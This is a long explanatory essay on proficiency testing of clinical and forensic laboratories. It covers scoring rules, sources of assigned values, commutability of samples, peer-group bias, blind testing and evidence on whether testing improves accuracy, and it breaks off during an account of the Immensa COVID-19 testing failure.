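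Suppose the assigned value for glucose is 100 milligrams per deciliter, s is 3, and a laboratory reports 107. Its z-score is 7/3, or 2.3, which is a warning. The result still passes under the American rule, because an error of up to 8 percent is acceptable here, which allows answers from 92 to 108. For a sample at 60, 8 percent would be only 4.8, so the 6-milligram limit applies and answers from 54 to 66 pass.

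If s is calculated from the participants' results, a laboratory's z-score depends on how widely the other results scatter. Had they scattered twice as widely, the same answer of 107 would have received an acceptable score of 1.2. Horowitz and Roberts, in *Proficiency Testing*, an article from about 2012 for laboratory staff, explain that schemes often set the limit at three standard deviations because a limit of two would fail about 5 percent of laboratories on any given test. They call passing such a test "hardly a badge of honor". In one survey they describe, 25 laboratories used the same method to measure vitamin D. Their results averaged 120 nanograms per milliliter, with a standard deviation of 58 percent of that average, so limits of three standard deviations would have accepted everything from zero to about 329.

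### Where the assigned value comes from

Whoever runs the scheme also has to decide what the right answer is. The table lists the main ways to do this, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Source | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weighed-in amount | Someone weighs a pure substance into the sample | Serum already contains an unknown amount of most analytes |
| Certified reference material | The scheme uses a material whose certificate states a value and its uncertainty | Few exist, and some behave differently from patients' blood |
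| Reference method | A specialist laboratory measures the sample by a slow, highly accurate procedure | It is expensive, and some analytes have no such method |
| Expert laboratories | Selected laboratories measure the sample and the scheme uses their consensus | The experts may share an error |
| Robust average of all participants | The scheme averages everyone's answers in a way that limits the effect of wild ones | The most popular method dominates |
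| Peer group average | The scheme averages the answers of laboratories with similar instruments and methods | It hides any bias that the group shares |

Sunderman could use the first source in 1946 because a solution of glucose in water contains only what the chemist put in it. Schemes that use serum can get part of the same benefit by mixing samples. If a reference method finds creatinine of 1 in one serum and 3 in another, an equal mixture should contain 2, so nobody has to measure the mixture. The College has used this approach in a creatinine survey, where two of the samples were measured with a reference method and the values for the rest were calculated from the mixing ratios.

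The stronger sources in this ranking sometimes depend on the weaker ones. *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration* (Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez, 2025) describes three certified reference materials for metals in blood. One is certified to contain 182 ± 11 micrograms of lead per liter. That value came from a comparison among laboratories of proven competence, so it partly reflects expert agreement.

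American rules let a scheme designate "referee" laboratories, whose agreement can determine the correct answer. To qualify, a laboratory needs at least a year of satisfactory proficiency testing for the analyte in question. This is a little circular, because if the earlier assigned values were averages, the referees have a record of agreeing with the average.

Averages need protection against extreme results. Under the American rule, one kind of assigned value is the mean of all participants' results after removing any that are more than three standard deviations from the original mean. This works in large groups but cannot remove any result from a group of ten, the smallest that counts as a full peer group under the rule. If nine laboratories report 100 and the tenth reports 1,000, the mean is 190 and the standard deviation is about 285. The extreme result stays in because it is only 2.8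 standard deviations from the mean. With an assigned value of 190, all ten laboratories would fail a glucose test. The scheme's staff would presumably notice, but the median, one kind of robust average, would give 100 without their intervention.

### A chain from pure cholesterol to a patient

Traceability is an unbroken chain of calibrations linking a routine result to a reference method or material. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Practical considerations on redesigning internal quality control process to verify the traceability*, describe how manufacturers build the lower part of such a chain. For cholesterol, the whole of it runs roughly like this:

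1. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American measurement institute, supplies pure cholesterol with a certificate.
2. A reference laboratory weighs out some of it, uses it to calibrate a reference method, and measures the cholesterol in serum.
3. A manufacturer uses values from the reference method to set the value of a working calibrator, which it keeps for itself.
4. The manufacturer uses the working calibrator to set the value of each batch of calibrator that it sells.
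5. A hospital laboratory calibrates its analyzer with that product and measures a patient's blood.

The reference method in the second step may be isotope dilution. Vierbaum, Kaiser and colleagues (2026), in *Strengthening the interpretation of longitudinal EQA data*, explain how INSTAND, a German organizer of testing schemes, uses it to set assigned values. A chemist adds a weighed amount of cholesterol with two heavier carbon atoms in each molecule to the serum and lets it mix thoroughly with the cholesterol already there. The chemist then extracts the cholesterol and measures the ratio of ordinary to heavy molecules with a mass spectrometer, which separates molecules by mass. If there is twice as much ordinary cholesterol as heavy, the serum contained twice the weight that the chemist added, apart from a small correction for the difference in mass. Losing half of the cholesterol during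 extraction would not affect the result, because both kinds would be lost in equal proportion. INSTAND makes six measurements for each value, two a day for three days.

Each step adds uncertainty. Suppose the reference method contributes 0.5 percent, the working calibrator 1, the commercial calibrator 1 and the analyzer 2. If these errors are independent, the total is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 2.5 percent. A bias near the top is more troublesome because it affects every result below it. Cheng and colleagues list the references for six widely used analyzer systems, all of which trace cholesterol to the same older chemical method at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. If that method were biased, all six systems could share the error and still agree with one another. A scheme that sets its values by isotope dilution might detect the bias.

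Hemoglobin A1c, the share of hemoglobin with sugar attached to it, is the usual example of success. Doctors use it to follow diabetes and compare it with the same treatment targets everywhere, so results must be accurate as well as consistent. In 1996 the College began sending out pooled whole blood from patients with diabetes, with values from reference laboratories. It later began grading against those values, so a laboratory that exactly matched its peer group could fail. Horowitz and Roberts report that after about 15 years most laboratories were well within 0.5 percentage points of the reference value, or between 6.5 and 7.5 percent for a true value of 7 percent. They credit manufacturers with improving their methods.

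One such change occurred with bioMérieux's testosterone test. Vierbaum, Kaiser and colleagues (2026) report in *Using native human sera to assess the suitability of external quality assessment* that laboratories using the test averaged about 24 percent below the reference value in October 2020 and less than 14 percent below it a year later. The researchers think the manufacturer may have recalibrated the test against a higher reference, but they don't show that this caused the change.

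A documented chain doesn't guarantee that results agree. Over four years, Spanish laboratories tested samples that behaved like patients' blood and had values assigned by reference methods. Ricós and colleagues report that the different methods agreed closely enough to count as standardized for only 2 of 18 analytes, potassium and the enzyme creatine kinase. Later unpublished results for glucose, calcium and bilirubin met the standard in some years but not others, possibly because manufacturers had changed batches of calibrator or allowed too much uncertainty in the middle of the chain.

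### Does the sample behave like blood?

A scheme can mislead even when its assigned value is perfect, because routine methods may respond differently to the sample than to a patient's blood. A material is commutable if, across different methods, a given amount of the analyte produces the same response in it as in patients' specimens. Linsinger and colleagues stress that commutability depends on the methods as well as the material, so a sample may be commutable for one pair of methods and not for another.

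Suppose two methods both read 100 on a patient's serum, but a preservative in the scheme's test sample makes the second method read 115. The scheme then reports a 15 percent disagreement that doesn't occur in patients' samples. A preservative can also hide a real error. A method that reads 15 percent low on patients' samples may look accurate if the preservative raises its reading by the same amount.

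In the College's vitamin D survey, the averages of four peer groups ranged from 51 to 120 nanograms per milliliter on one processed sample, but only from 24 to 30 on fresh frozen serum, which had hardly been processed. The group with the highest average on the processed sample had the lowest on the serum, so anyone who had used the processed samples to decide which laboratories read too high would have got it backward.

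In the 2000s the Dutch scheme sent laboratories commutable samples for six enzymes along with its regular processed ones. Depending on the enzyme, results varied between laboratories by 2.2 to 4.9 percent on the commutable samples and by 4.6 to 10.8 percent on the processed ones. Roughly half of the apparent disagreement on the processed samples therefore seems to have come from the samples themselves, and a laboratory could have spent a long time looking for a fault that was not in its equipment.

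Schemes still have practical reasons for using processed samples. They need enough serum for hundreds of laboratories, some of it with concentrations found only in sick people, who can't safely give large amounts of blood. Horowitz and Roberts mention that when the College was short of serum rich in one form of vitamin D, it gave donors high doses of the vitamin, with an ethics board's approval. Testing each processed batch for commutability is also difficult. In *Experiences and challenges for EQA providers in assessing the commutability*, Vierbaum, Kaiser and colleagues (2024), some of them at INSTAND, explain that the recommended procedure needs at least 30 fresh patient samples, measured by as many methods as possible. They consider this unmanageable for an organizer that uses many batches a year. Even a dedicated study may not establish whether a sample is commutable. Linsinger and colleagues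 used 42 blood samples, and most of their comparisons were still inconclusive.

INSTAND tried a cheaper approach, sending a few native sera, which are human sera with nothing added, along with its routine processed samples. Participation was voluntary, and the sera had to leave for the laboratories within 50 hours of donation. In the study of hormones, which used surveys from 2020 and 2021, laboratories with Siemens's IMMULITE testosterone test averaged 3.6 percent below the reference value on processed samples but 28.4 percent below it on native sera. A scheme using only processed samples would have missed nearly all of this error. German rules allow deviations of up to 35 percent for testosterone, so the average laboratory in this group would have passed even on the native sera.

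For Beckman's progesterone test, the processed samples tended to make the laboratories look worse than they were. Most of the other combinations of hormone and test seemed acceptable, although four remained unclear.

The other 2026 study covered more routine analytes. In May 2024 INSTAND sent four native sera to 493 laboratories and received nearly 400 results for each. For cholesterol, urea and an enzyme-based creatinine test, most methods averaged within 4 percent of the reference values on native sera. The same methods did less well on seven processed batches that Vierbaum and colleagues examined from surveys over 14 months. On one group of Beckman Coulter analyzers, average bias for creatinine ranged from −2.7 to 0.3 percent on native sera but reached 23.9 percent on a processed batch. The German limit is 20 percent, so a typical laboratory in that group would have failed if judged against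 the reference value, even though its method worked well on native sera.

All three batches that caused this problem came from one supplier. The survey with native sera used another supplier's samples, so it could not have revealed the problem by itself. But native serum gave more erratic results for the liver enzyme GGT, perhaps because the enzyme decayed in transit without a stabilizer or because its activity was already low.

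### When a whole peer group is wrong

Peer groups are a sensible response to samples like the vitamin D ones. If a preservative makes one brand of analyzer read twice as high as another, comparing every laboratory with the overall average would penalize some for the brand they bought. Comparing each laboratory with others that use the same brand largely cancels the effect of the preservative, but it also hides the brand's own bias.

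Suppose 20 laboratories use a glucose method that reads 8 percent too high. The scheme sends a sample whose true value is 100, and the laboratories report answers from 104 to 112. Their average, 108, becomes the assigned value. The American limit accepts answers within 8 percent of the assigned value, or from 99.4 to 116.6, so all 20 laboratories pass. If the standard deviation is 2, every z-score is also between -2 and 2. But a patient whose fasting glucose is really 120 will get a result of about 130 from a typical laboratory in the group, which is above the usual threshold of 126 for diabetes.

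The scoring also discourages laboratories from fixing the problem. The laboratory that reported 104 is the most accurate of the 20, but it has one of the worst z-scores. If another laboratory recalibrated its instrument correctly and reported 99, one unit from the true value, it would fail. If the sample were commutable and the assigned value of 100 came from a reference method, laboratories reporting 92 to 108 would pass and all those reporting above 108 would fail.

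Something similar has happened with creatinine, which doctors use to estimate how well the kidneys work. In data published in 2005, one peer group averaged within 5 percent of the true value on processed samples but about 8 percent too high on fresh frozen serum. Even a reference value for the processed samples would not have exposed this bias, because the group's results on them were close to the true value. According to Horowitz and Roberts, only 9 of 50 peer groups met the accuracy goal of a national kidney disease program.

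Results for testosterone in women were much worse. A reference method measured 7.4 nanograms per deciliter in one woman's sample. Two peer groups, both using automated tests that the Food and Drug Administration had cleared for sale, averaged 33.4 and 20.2. A laboratory that matched the first group's average would have reported more than four times the true amount. On samples from men, whose levels are far higher, about 80 percent of laboratories came within 14 percent of the true value. Comparing laboratories only within their peer groups would not have shown that the methods were adequate for testing men but close to useless for testing women.

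### Schemes with no independent answer

Many clinical schemes operate without an independently known answer. Procalcitonin, for example, which doctors use to help detect serious bacterial infections, has neither a high-level reference method nor a primary standard, so schemes can compare laboratories' results only with a consensus value. For other analytes a reference method exists, but the samples aren't commutable or the organizer can't afford to use the method for every batch.

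In 2011 Miller and colleagues sorted schemes into six categories by what they can measure, as Ricós and colleagues recount. The table reduces these to three by pairing categories that differ in whether laboratories measure a sample once or more than once. Repeated measurements also show a laboratory's imprecision.

| Samples | Source of the assigned value | What the scheme can measure |
|---|---|---|
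| Commutable | Reference method | How accurate each laboratory and each method is |
| Commutable | Participants' results | How far methods differ from each other, but not which is right |
| Not commutable | Participants' results | Whether a laboratory gets the same answers as others using its method |

Many organizers still run schemes of the third type, which measure whether a laboratory uses its method as competently as its peers do. This is useful because a laboratory with a worn part, a spoiled vial of calibrator or a mistake in its calculations tends to stand out from the group, and its staff can fix these faults. The comparison does not reveal a bias in the method itself, but the staff could do little about that except complain to the manufacturer or buy another machine.

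How much a shared bias matters depends on how doctors use the result. If they compare the result with the same patient's earlier results from the same method, or with a normal range the laboratory established using that method, much of the bias cancels. If they compare it with a threshold from national guidelines, the full bias remains.

Horowitz and Roberts suggest getting more out of the cheaper schemes by having only some members of a peer group test expensive commutable samples. Those results show the method's bias, and the ordinary scheme shows how far each of the other laboratories is from the group. A laboratory 2 percent above a group that is 8 percent too high is probably about 10 percent too high. The approach requires the manufacturer to collect and share the results, and it assumes that all the laboratories run the method in the same way.

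The approach does not work for a laboratory that has designed its own method or altered a commercial one, because such a laboratory has no true peers. In mass spectrometry for vitamin D, for example, each laboratory's procedure is slightly different, so an average over them describes no particular method. Horowitz and Roberts advise such a laboratory to run its own tests on samples with reference values.

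## Does a good test score mean that patients' results are accurate?

Even when a scheme's samples behave like blood and its assigned values come from a reference method, a passing score rests on five samples that the staff usually know are tests. To apply the score to patients' results, we have to assume that five samples are enough to judge by and that the staff treated them like patients' samples. Researchers have found problems with both assumptions, but also some good evidence that scores predict the accuracy of routine work.

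### What five samples can show

If one in ten of a laboratory's results falls outside the acceptable limits, and the errors occur at random, the chance that all five answers in a round are acceptable is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. The chance that exactly four are acceptable is 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 33 percent. Four is enough to pass, so this laboratory passes about 92 percent of rounds. The table gives the same calculation for other error rates. Its last column shows the chance of failing at least two of the year's three rounds, which can lead to sanctions.

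| Results outside the limits | Passes one round | Passes all three rounds | Fails at least two of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9% | 99.7% | Under 0.001% |
| 5% | 98% | 93% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 92% | 77% | 2% |
| 20% | 74% | 40% | 17% |
| 30% | 53% | 15% | 46% |

A laboratory that gets one result in five wrong therefore has about a five in six chance of avoiding sanctions for the year. A laboratory with an error rate of 18 percent would still get all 15 of the year's answers right about one time in twenty, so by the usual 95 percent standard, a perfect year rules out only error rates above about 18 percent. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent would take about 300 correct answers in a row, or 20 years of testing.

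Persistent errors are much easier to catch. Suppose a glucose method reads 10 percent too high, with a scatter of 2 percent, and the limit is 8 percent. About 84 percent of its results will be unacceptable, and it will pass fewer than three rounds in a thousand, as long as the assigned value does not share the bias. Five samples are enough to expose a bad calibration that lasts until the next mailing, but they are a poor way to find mistakes that affect one tube in ten and will nearly always miss a fault that comes and goes between rounds.

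Scores also tend to bunch at the top. Rej reports that 78 percent of the about 600 laboratories in New York's blood-count program scored 100 percent, and only two laboratories scored below the pass mark of 80. Such a test can pick out a few very weak laboratories, but it is almost no help in ranking the others.

### When the staff know it is a test

Before the 1988 law, some laboratories analyzed test samples several times and reported the average. Others gave them to their best analyst, or compared answers with another laboratory before sending them in. Regulators now forbid all of this, but laboratories are still tempted to do it because they can lose business over a bad score.

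Averaging alone can make a mediocre method look excellent. If a glucose method has no bias and a scatter of 4 percent, a single measurement, which is what patients get, will fall outside the 8 percent limit about one time in 22. The average of four measurements has half the scatter and will fall outside the limit about one time in 16,000. But Rej, who reviewed test records and inspections for two decades, found that giving test samples special treatment sometimes made the results worse.

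In blind testing, the organizer disguises the samples as routine work, so the staff have no reason to treat them differently. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) summarizes an early national comparison that LaMotte and colleagues published in 1977. Laboratories received one set of samples openly and another disguised as ordinary submissions. They made more errors on the disguised samples, both false negatives and false positives.

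Urine testing for drugs of abuse was an obvious thing to check next, since a wrong result can make someone lose a job or a place in a treatment program. Hansen, Caudill and Boone sent disguised urine samples to 13 laboratories for the Centers for Disease Control and published the results in 1985 as *Crisis in Drug Testing*. The laboratories often failed to find drugs that were present. Four years later, Frings and colleagues reported a blind study of 31 laboratories in which 97 percent of the results were accurate and there were no false positives. Drug testing may have improved in between, but we can't conclude that from the dates alone because the two studies used different laboratories and samples.

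Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988), in *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, tested 50 commercial laboratories with both open and blind samples. They collected drug-free urine and added common drugs to some of it at the levels that casual use would produce. The blind samples produced more apparent false negatives than the open ones. Some of these may not have been real errors, because Davis and colleagues had considerable trouble running the blind tests and comparing them with the open ones. A laboratory might report a trace of a drug on a known test but leave it out of a routine report because the client had asked only about larger amounts. The laboratories were also volunteers, which probably made the results look better than they would for laboratories in general.

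In *Evaluation of blood lead proficiency testing* (2001), Parsons, Reilly and colleagues made a closer comparison, using samples from the same pools of blood sent both openly and in disguise. They used up to 72 pools and up to 42 certified laboratories, and scored answers by the federal rule for lead, which allowed an error of 4 micrograms per deciliter or 10 percent, whichever was greater. The laboratories got 4.5 percent of the open samples wrong and 17.7 percent of the disguised ones. Parsons and colleagues concluded that about 60 percent of laboratories made special efforts on the open samples, but judged most of the differences clinically insignificant.

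A fourfold rise in failures can be insignificant because fixed limits can turn a small increase in scatter into a large increase in failures. If the results follow a bell curve around the right value, 4.5 percent of them fall outside limits set at two standard deviations, and 17.7 percent fall outside limits set at 1.35 standard deviations. With a limit of 4 micrograms, a rise in the standard deviation from 2 to 3 micrograms is enough to produce the whole difference. An extra microgram of scatter would rarely change what a doctor does, except for a child whose result is close to the level that calls for action.

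Parsons and colleagues also thought that the differences were unlikely to affect laboratories' cumulative scores. That is harder to accept for the group as a whole, because if every laboratory had the blind error rate, about 22 percent would fail a given round, compared with 2 percent at the open rate. It could still be true of most individual laboratories if a minority made most of the errors.

Identifying fungi depends more on a person's judgment than measuring lead does. *Evaluation of mycology laboratory proficiency testing* (Reilly and colleagues, 1999) compared laboratories' identifications of fungi in test samples with their identifications of the same species in patients' specimens. The test results came from 188 laboratories in New York's open scheme between 1982 and 1994, and the patient results came from the routine work of 88 of those laboratories in 1989 and 1991. Error rates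 were similar for *Candida albicans*, a very common yeast, but the laboratories made significantly more errors in routine work for *Candida tropicalis*, *Candida glabrata* and several other common disease-causing fungi.

Extra care with the test samples could explain part of this gap, but so could the samples themselves, which were ideal examples of each fungus, grown under the best conditions. A fungus from a patient may look much less like the textbook picture. Past results in the open scheme predicted later error rates there quite accurately, but they were a poor guide to how often the same laboratories misidentified several of the fungi that infect patients.

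Nearly all of these comparisons find that laboratories do better on open samples than on disguised ones, but the gap varies considerably, and not all of it comes from analysts taking extra care with open samples. Mistakes in logging in a disguised sample or reporting its result also count against the laboratory, while an open sample skips most of those steps. A blind test therefore better reflects what happens to a patient's specimen, but it makes the effect of extra care harder to isolate.

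### Checking patients' own results

A more direct approach is to remeasure some patients' specimens instead of using test samples. New York's inspectors did this for cholesterol and the asthma drug theophylline. The laboratories had reported their results before the inspectors arrived, so nobody could have given the specimens special treatment.

Rej compared the findings with the same laboratories' proficiency scores, and the two agreed very well. For theophylline, every laboratory with a substandard score was also substandard on patients' specimens, and 94 percent of those with passing scores were adequate in routine work. A laboratory's bias on test samples also correlated with its bias on patients' specimens. For cholesterol, the laboratories averaged 1.47 percent above the reference method on patients' specimens, about the same as on test samples. Around 12 percent of their results for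 patients were more than 10 percent off, compared with around 15 percent on test samples.

This is probably the best evidence that proficiency scores reflect the accuracy of patients' results, and it would be hard to explain if most laboratories passed only by taking special care with the test samples. But each laboratory contributed only two sera, too few to measure its routine work precisely. Cholesterol and theophylline are also favorable cases, because both keep well in a freezer and have good reference methods. Rej chose calcium for the next study partly because it has the same advantages. The result may not apply to tests for fungi, or to any test that depends heavily on how a person reads a specimen.

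New York also compared mailed tests with surprise ones. For blood gas tests, which measure the oxygen, carbon dioxide and acidity of blood, the state mailed laboratories four sets of samples and had inspectors bring a fifth on an unannounced visit. A laboratory that expects a mailed sample can recalibrate its instrument or replace a worn electrode beforehand, but it can't do so with an inspector waiting. The average score was 91.6 percent on the mailed samples and 87.6 percent on the surprise ones. Scores on one predicted about half of the variation in scores on the other. Rej calls this a high degree of correlation, which is fair for so few samples, though half of the variation is still unexplained.

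### Keeping blind tests going

Running blind tests all year takes more deception than an occasional blind study. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyzes evidence mainly for the city's police, began blind testing in 2015, starting with blood alcohol and later adding drugs, firearms, fingerprints, DNA and digital evidence. A separate quality division, which reports directly to senior management, creates the test cases.

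To simulate a drunk-driving case, the division buys tubes of blood with a known alcohol concentration and removes the supplier's labels. It packs them in the same kit the police use and fills out the form with a name from a fake-name website, an invented driver's license number and a real case number from the police records system. Someone then takes the kit to the police property room, where it gets a barcode like any other evidence. An analyst passes if the expected concentration falls within the stated uncertainty of the reported one.

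Other kinds of evidence need more preparation. Every member of staff has fingerprints on file in the state and federal databases, so an analyst who searched those would find a colleague. The center therefore registered five sets of staff fingerprints under false names in the local database. It also invents only burglaries, car thefts and similar crimes, because the rules for those call for a local search. For DNA, the laboratory compares each unknown profile with an internal list that includes staff and purchased samples, which keeps profiles from invented cases out of the national database. Analysts can also see who requested a test, so police officers have to let the quality division make requests in their names.

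From 2015 to 2018, the division submitted 973 blind samples. The analysts finished 901 and spotted 51 as tests. So the disguise usually works, although an analyst could suspect a case without telling anyone. The program tests the whole path from the property room to the report. But the division writes the tests for its own organization and decides what counts as satisfactory, so unlike proficiency testing, the program isn't an outside check.

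The firearms results show how much the definition of a satisfactory answer can matter. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 blind cases in which examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases to decide whether the same gun had fired them. The examiners never matched items from different guns or ruled out a match between items from the same gun. But they called 225 (43 percent) of the 529 comparisons with a definite right answer inconclusive. For pairs from different guns, the figure was 74 percent. (The paper gives an overall figure of 40.3 percent because it includes 29 unsuitable items in the total.)

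The laboratory had deliberately made some comparisons hard, and it counts an inconclusive answer as satisfactory if the evidence justified it. This is reasonable because damaged bullets often can't support a firm answer, but an examiner can't fail for being too cautious on a test that accepts "inconclusive." All 304 firm answers were correct. They came from only 51 cases, however, and answers within a case are not independent. Even with no errors in 51 cases, the true share of cases with an error could be as high as about 6 percent.

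The center aims to make blind cases about 5 percent of its firearms work, or roughly one a month. Each blind case takes examiners' time away from real cases, and every comparison needs a second examiner. Hundl and colleagues describe the procedures in great detail because they want other laboratories to adopt them.

In an earlier American project, *Developing Criteria for Model External DNA Proficiency Testing* (2001), Peterson and Gaensslen were more discouraged by the cost of blind testing. They ran 15 blind DNA tests through police departments and other laboratories. In the first ten tests, one laboratory recognized its case as a test, and two others never finished theirs, one because of a backlog and the other because of a misunderstanding with the police. All the returned results were accurate. The researchers estimated that a blind test would cost 7 to 50 times as much as an open one,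 depending on the design. Sending one a year to each of 150 laboratories would cost $220,000 to $1.51 million, or roughly $1,500 to $10,000 per test.

On the project's advisory panel, supporters of blind testing argued that it covers the selection of evidence as well as the analysis, and that examiners stay more alert when any case might be a test. Opponents doubted that DNA laboratories had a serious problem, and feared that blind tests would take money from quality checks that already worked. Some also objected to asking police officers to deceive laboratories. Congress had heard in 1991 that the law already required clinical laboratories to take blind tests. The law did not require this, and Peterson and Gaensslen found no national program of blind tests for those laboratories.

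The panel recommended postponing a national blind program and auditing closed cases instead, with the evidence retested when an auditor saw a reason to do so. This is close to what New York did with patients' serum, and it avoids the fake names. Retesting requires leftover evidence, however. Most laboratories reported that only about 5 percent of their DNA analyses used up the whole sample, but those may include some of the hardest cases, where an error would be most likely.

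### Does testing make laboratories more accurate?

Even if scores predict accuracy, testing may not improve it. In 2008 an expert group reviewed the evidence for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Peterson and colleagues, who wrote the group's report, found that laboratories' scores clearly improve as they gain experience with proficiency testing. But they found no study that unequivocally showed that testing reduced errors in routine work, even after 60 years of testing and 20 years of a law that required it.

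They gave six explanations for the rising scores, some of which would help patients more than others.

| Explanation for higher scores | Does it imply better results for patients? |
|---|---|
| Laboratories with chronically poor scores stopped doing the test or fixed their problems | Not necessarily |
| Schemes improved their samples and report forms | Not necessarily |
| Laboratories became familiar with the scheme | Not necessarily |
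| Laboratories found and corrected problems with their methods | Probably |
| Laboratories adopted more accurate and consistent methods | Probably |
| Staff became better trained and more skilled | Probably |

Peterson and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much each explanation contributes. They may judge the first one a little too harshly, because a laboratory that fixes a chronic problem helps its patients, and one that gives up a test may send its specimens to a better laboratory. The last three have a different weakness, which is that manufacturers might have sold better instruments, and colleges might have trained better technicians, without proficiency testing.

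In *Proficiency testing in a medical-needs context*, Lott, Manning and Kyler (1989) found that scatter had fallen steadily over 20 years for most common chemistry tests, and suggested that proficiency testing may have prompted this. But they also thought that the quality of results depended largely on the available technology, and laboratories were replacing manual methods with machines during those years, which could also explain the improvement.

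There is better evidence that failing a test leads laboratories to find real faults. In one College of American Pathologists study, laboratory directors investigated repeated unacceptable results, and in half of the investigations they found and corrected a problem with the instrument, the method or another technical part of the work. Only 4.4 percent of the failures came from the test's format or materials. In another study of failures, cited by Peterson and colleagues, more than half of the laboratories were using wider limits in their internal quality control than the manufacturer recommended, and many were diluting samples incorrectly. Correcting either problem should help patients too, since the same instruments and staff handle their specimens.

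But a laboratory can't always tell from a bad score what to fix. *Laboratory evaluation and assistance efforts* (Boone, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) describes how the Centers for Disease Control sent trained staff to laboratories that were having trouble with its mailed tests. The staff reviewed procedures, traced errors using samples with carefully established values, and helped to correct them. If a laboratory improved after such a visit, the mailed test would have helped by identifying it, but the visit may well have contributed more to the improvement.

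Scores often rise most steeply right after a scheme starts. When New York introduced tests for two hormones that control the reproductive system, laboratories averaged 80.1 percent for the first and 85.3 percent for the second. Four months later the averages were 91.4 and 96.6 percent, and the number of failing laboratories had dropped from 19 to 6 for the first and from 10 to 1 for the second. Rej attributes this partly to better work and partly to laboratories that stopped offering the tests. In the College's schemes, scores improved for three or four years, much as they would if people were learning to take a test, and then kept improving more slowly. Peterson and colleagues attribute the slower improvement to better laboratory work. That is plausible, but steadily improving instruments would have the same effect on scores.

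Results from the first federal program were less encouraging. Finkel and Rowen (1973), in *Clinical Laboratory Performance Analysis Using Proficiency Test Statistics*, studied its first two years for the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST). They used results for 13 common blood measurements from 268 licensed laboratories and several hundred volunteers. They expressed each error as a percentage of the assigned value, so a cholesterol result of 185 counted as 11 percent too high when the assigned value was 166.5. To see the effect of experience, they aligned the licensed laboratories' results by how long each laboratory had been in the program. Average accuracy did not change meaningfully for any of the 13 measurements, but the results became less scattered, and the reduction in scatter was often much larger among the volunteers.

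A modest drop in scatter can halve the share of large errors, even if the average does not change. Errors in opposite directions seem to have canceled out in Finkel and Rowen's averages, so a group could have a perfect average while most of its members were far from the right answer. If the average is right and the standard deviation falls from 10 percent to 7, the share of answers more than 10 percent off falls from 32 percent to about 15. But the laboratories knew which samples were tests, and some were sending portions to other laboratories to confirm their answers. An increase in this practice would also have reduced the scatter, without helping any patients.

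They also looked for features that distinguished the better laboratories. It made no significant difference whether the supervisor had a bachelor's degree or a doctorate, or whether the laboratory took part in other testing or accreditation programs. Only the analytical method seemed to matter, although they couldn't fully separate its effect from that of the laboratories that used it. In earlier studies, the College had reported significant improvement over 20 years, but New York City had found none between 1964 and 1968.

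The 1988 law brought in thousands of laboratories that had never faced federal testing. *Clinical Laboratory Performance on Proficiency Testing Samples* (1996), from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, covers about 1.2 million scores from 17,058 laboratories in 1994, the first year all of them had to take part. Hospital and independent laboratories, most of them used to regulation, performed satisfactorily 97 percent of the time. Laboratories in doctors' offices did so 89 percent of the time, and the remaining sites, such as community clinics and dialysis centers, 94 percent. For hemoglobin, the odds of an unsatisfactory score were six times as high in a doctor's office as in a hospital or independent laboratory.

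A comparison at a single date can't show why the groups with more experience of proficiency testing did best. The testing may have made them better, but other explanations fit equally well. Hospital laboratories also had more specialized staff, ran far more tests, and knew how to fill out the forms.

Scores rose over the following decade, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, was not convinced that the laboratories had improved. Sten Westgard (2008) quotes the office's 2006 report in *The Quality of Proficiency Testing*. The share of all laboratories with no failed tests rose from about 88 percent in 1998 to about 93 percent in 2003. But among laboratories that the College inspects, mostly in hospitals, the share with failures rose from 4.1 percent in 1999 to 6.8 percent in 2003.

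A drop in the failure rate may only mean that weak laboratories have left the tested group. Suppose 900 good laboratories each have a 5 percent chance of failing, and 100 poor ones each have a 50 percent chance. On average, 95 of the 1,000 will fail, or 9.5 percent. If 60 of the poor laboratories leave, about 65 of the remaining 940 will fail, or 6.9 percent, even though no laboratory has become more accurate.

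Patients would still benefit if the poor laboratories stopped testing altogether. But the law exempts laboratories that do only waived tests, and their number grew by about 33,700 between 1998 and 2004. Sten Westgard worried that the worst laboratories were moving to waived tests, where almost nobody would check their work. The figures don't show how many did, since many of the exempt laboratories may have been new. The program's officials pointed out that most of the improvement in scores had come before the recent growth in waived laboratories. The accountability office replied that the number of waived laboratories had also grown by about 26,600 between 1993 and 1998.

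To settle the matter, Peterson and colleagues recommended following the same laboratories for several years and comparing their scores with their errors on patients' specimens. This would also show which laboratories had dropped out. Researchers would need to record why each failure happened, because the federal database did not distinguish a bad measurement from a number copied onto the wrong line. They could measure errors on patients' specimens the way New York did in its audit of leftover serum. Finding a comparison group would be harder, because the law requires almost every laboratory that does the regulated tests to take part.

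## Which errors have these checks missed, and who noticed them?

Errors that pass every check never show up as failed tests, so proficiency scores reveal little about them. People usually discover these errors when other evidence contradicts the laboratory's result. The failures at Immensa, an English COVID-19 laboratory, and Theranos, an American blood-testing company, are unusually well documented because official inquiries and a criminal case followed.

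### Immensa's threshold

In September 2021 the private company Immensa began a new contract at its Wolverhampton laboratory for NHS Test and Trace, the government's testing service. It used PCR, which copies any viral genetic material in a swab until there is enough to detect. Staff must set a threshold for how much virus counts as a positive result, and Immensa's set it wrongly. From 2 September to 12 October the laboratory did 417,000 tests, and about 39,000 infected people probably received a negative result.

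That estimate comes from the *Final report of the Serious Untoward Incident investigation* by the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which absorbed Test and Trace during the incident. UKHSA first used results from similar groups to project that the swabs should have produced 52,000 positives. Immensa had reported 9,000, which left 43,000 missing, and UKHSA later revised the number missing to 39,000. The false negatives were about 9 percent of all the tests, but the laboratory had missed roughly four of every five infected people.

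Many of the people with false negative results presumably went back to work or school. *Epidemiological impact of a large number of false negative SARS-CoV-2 test results* (Hounsome, Herr and colleagues, 2024) compared the worst-affected areas with similar places elsewhere. Its central estimate was about 55,000 additional infections. The range for additional reported cases was wide, from 6,000 to 34,000.

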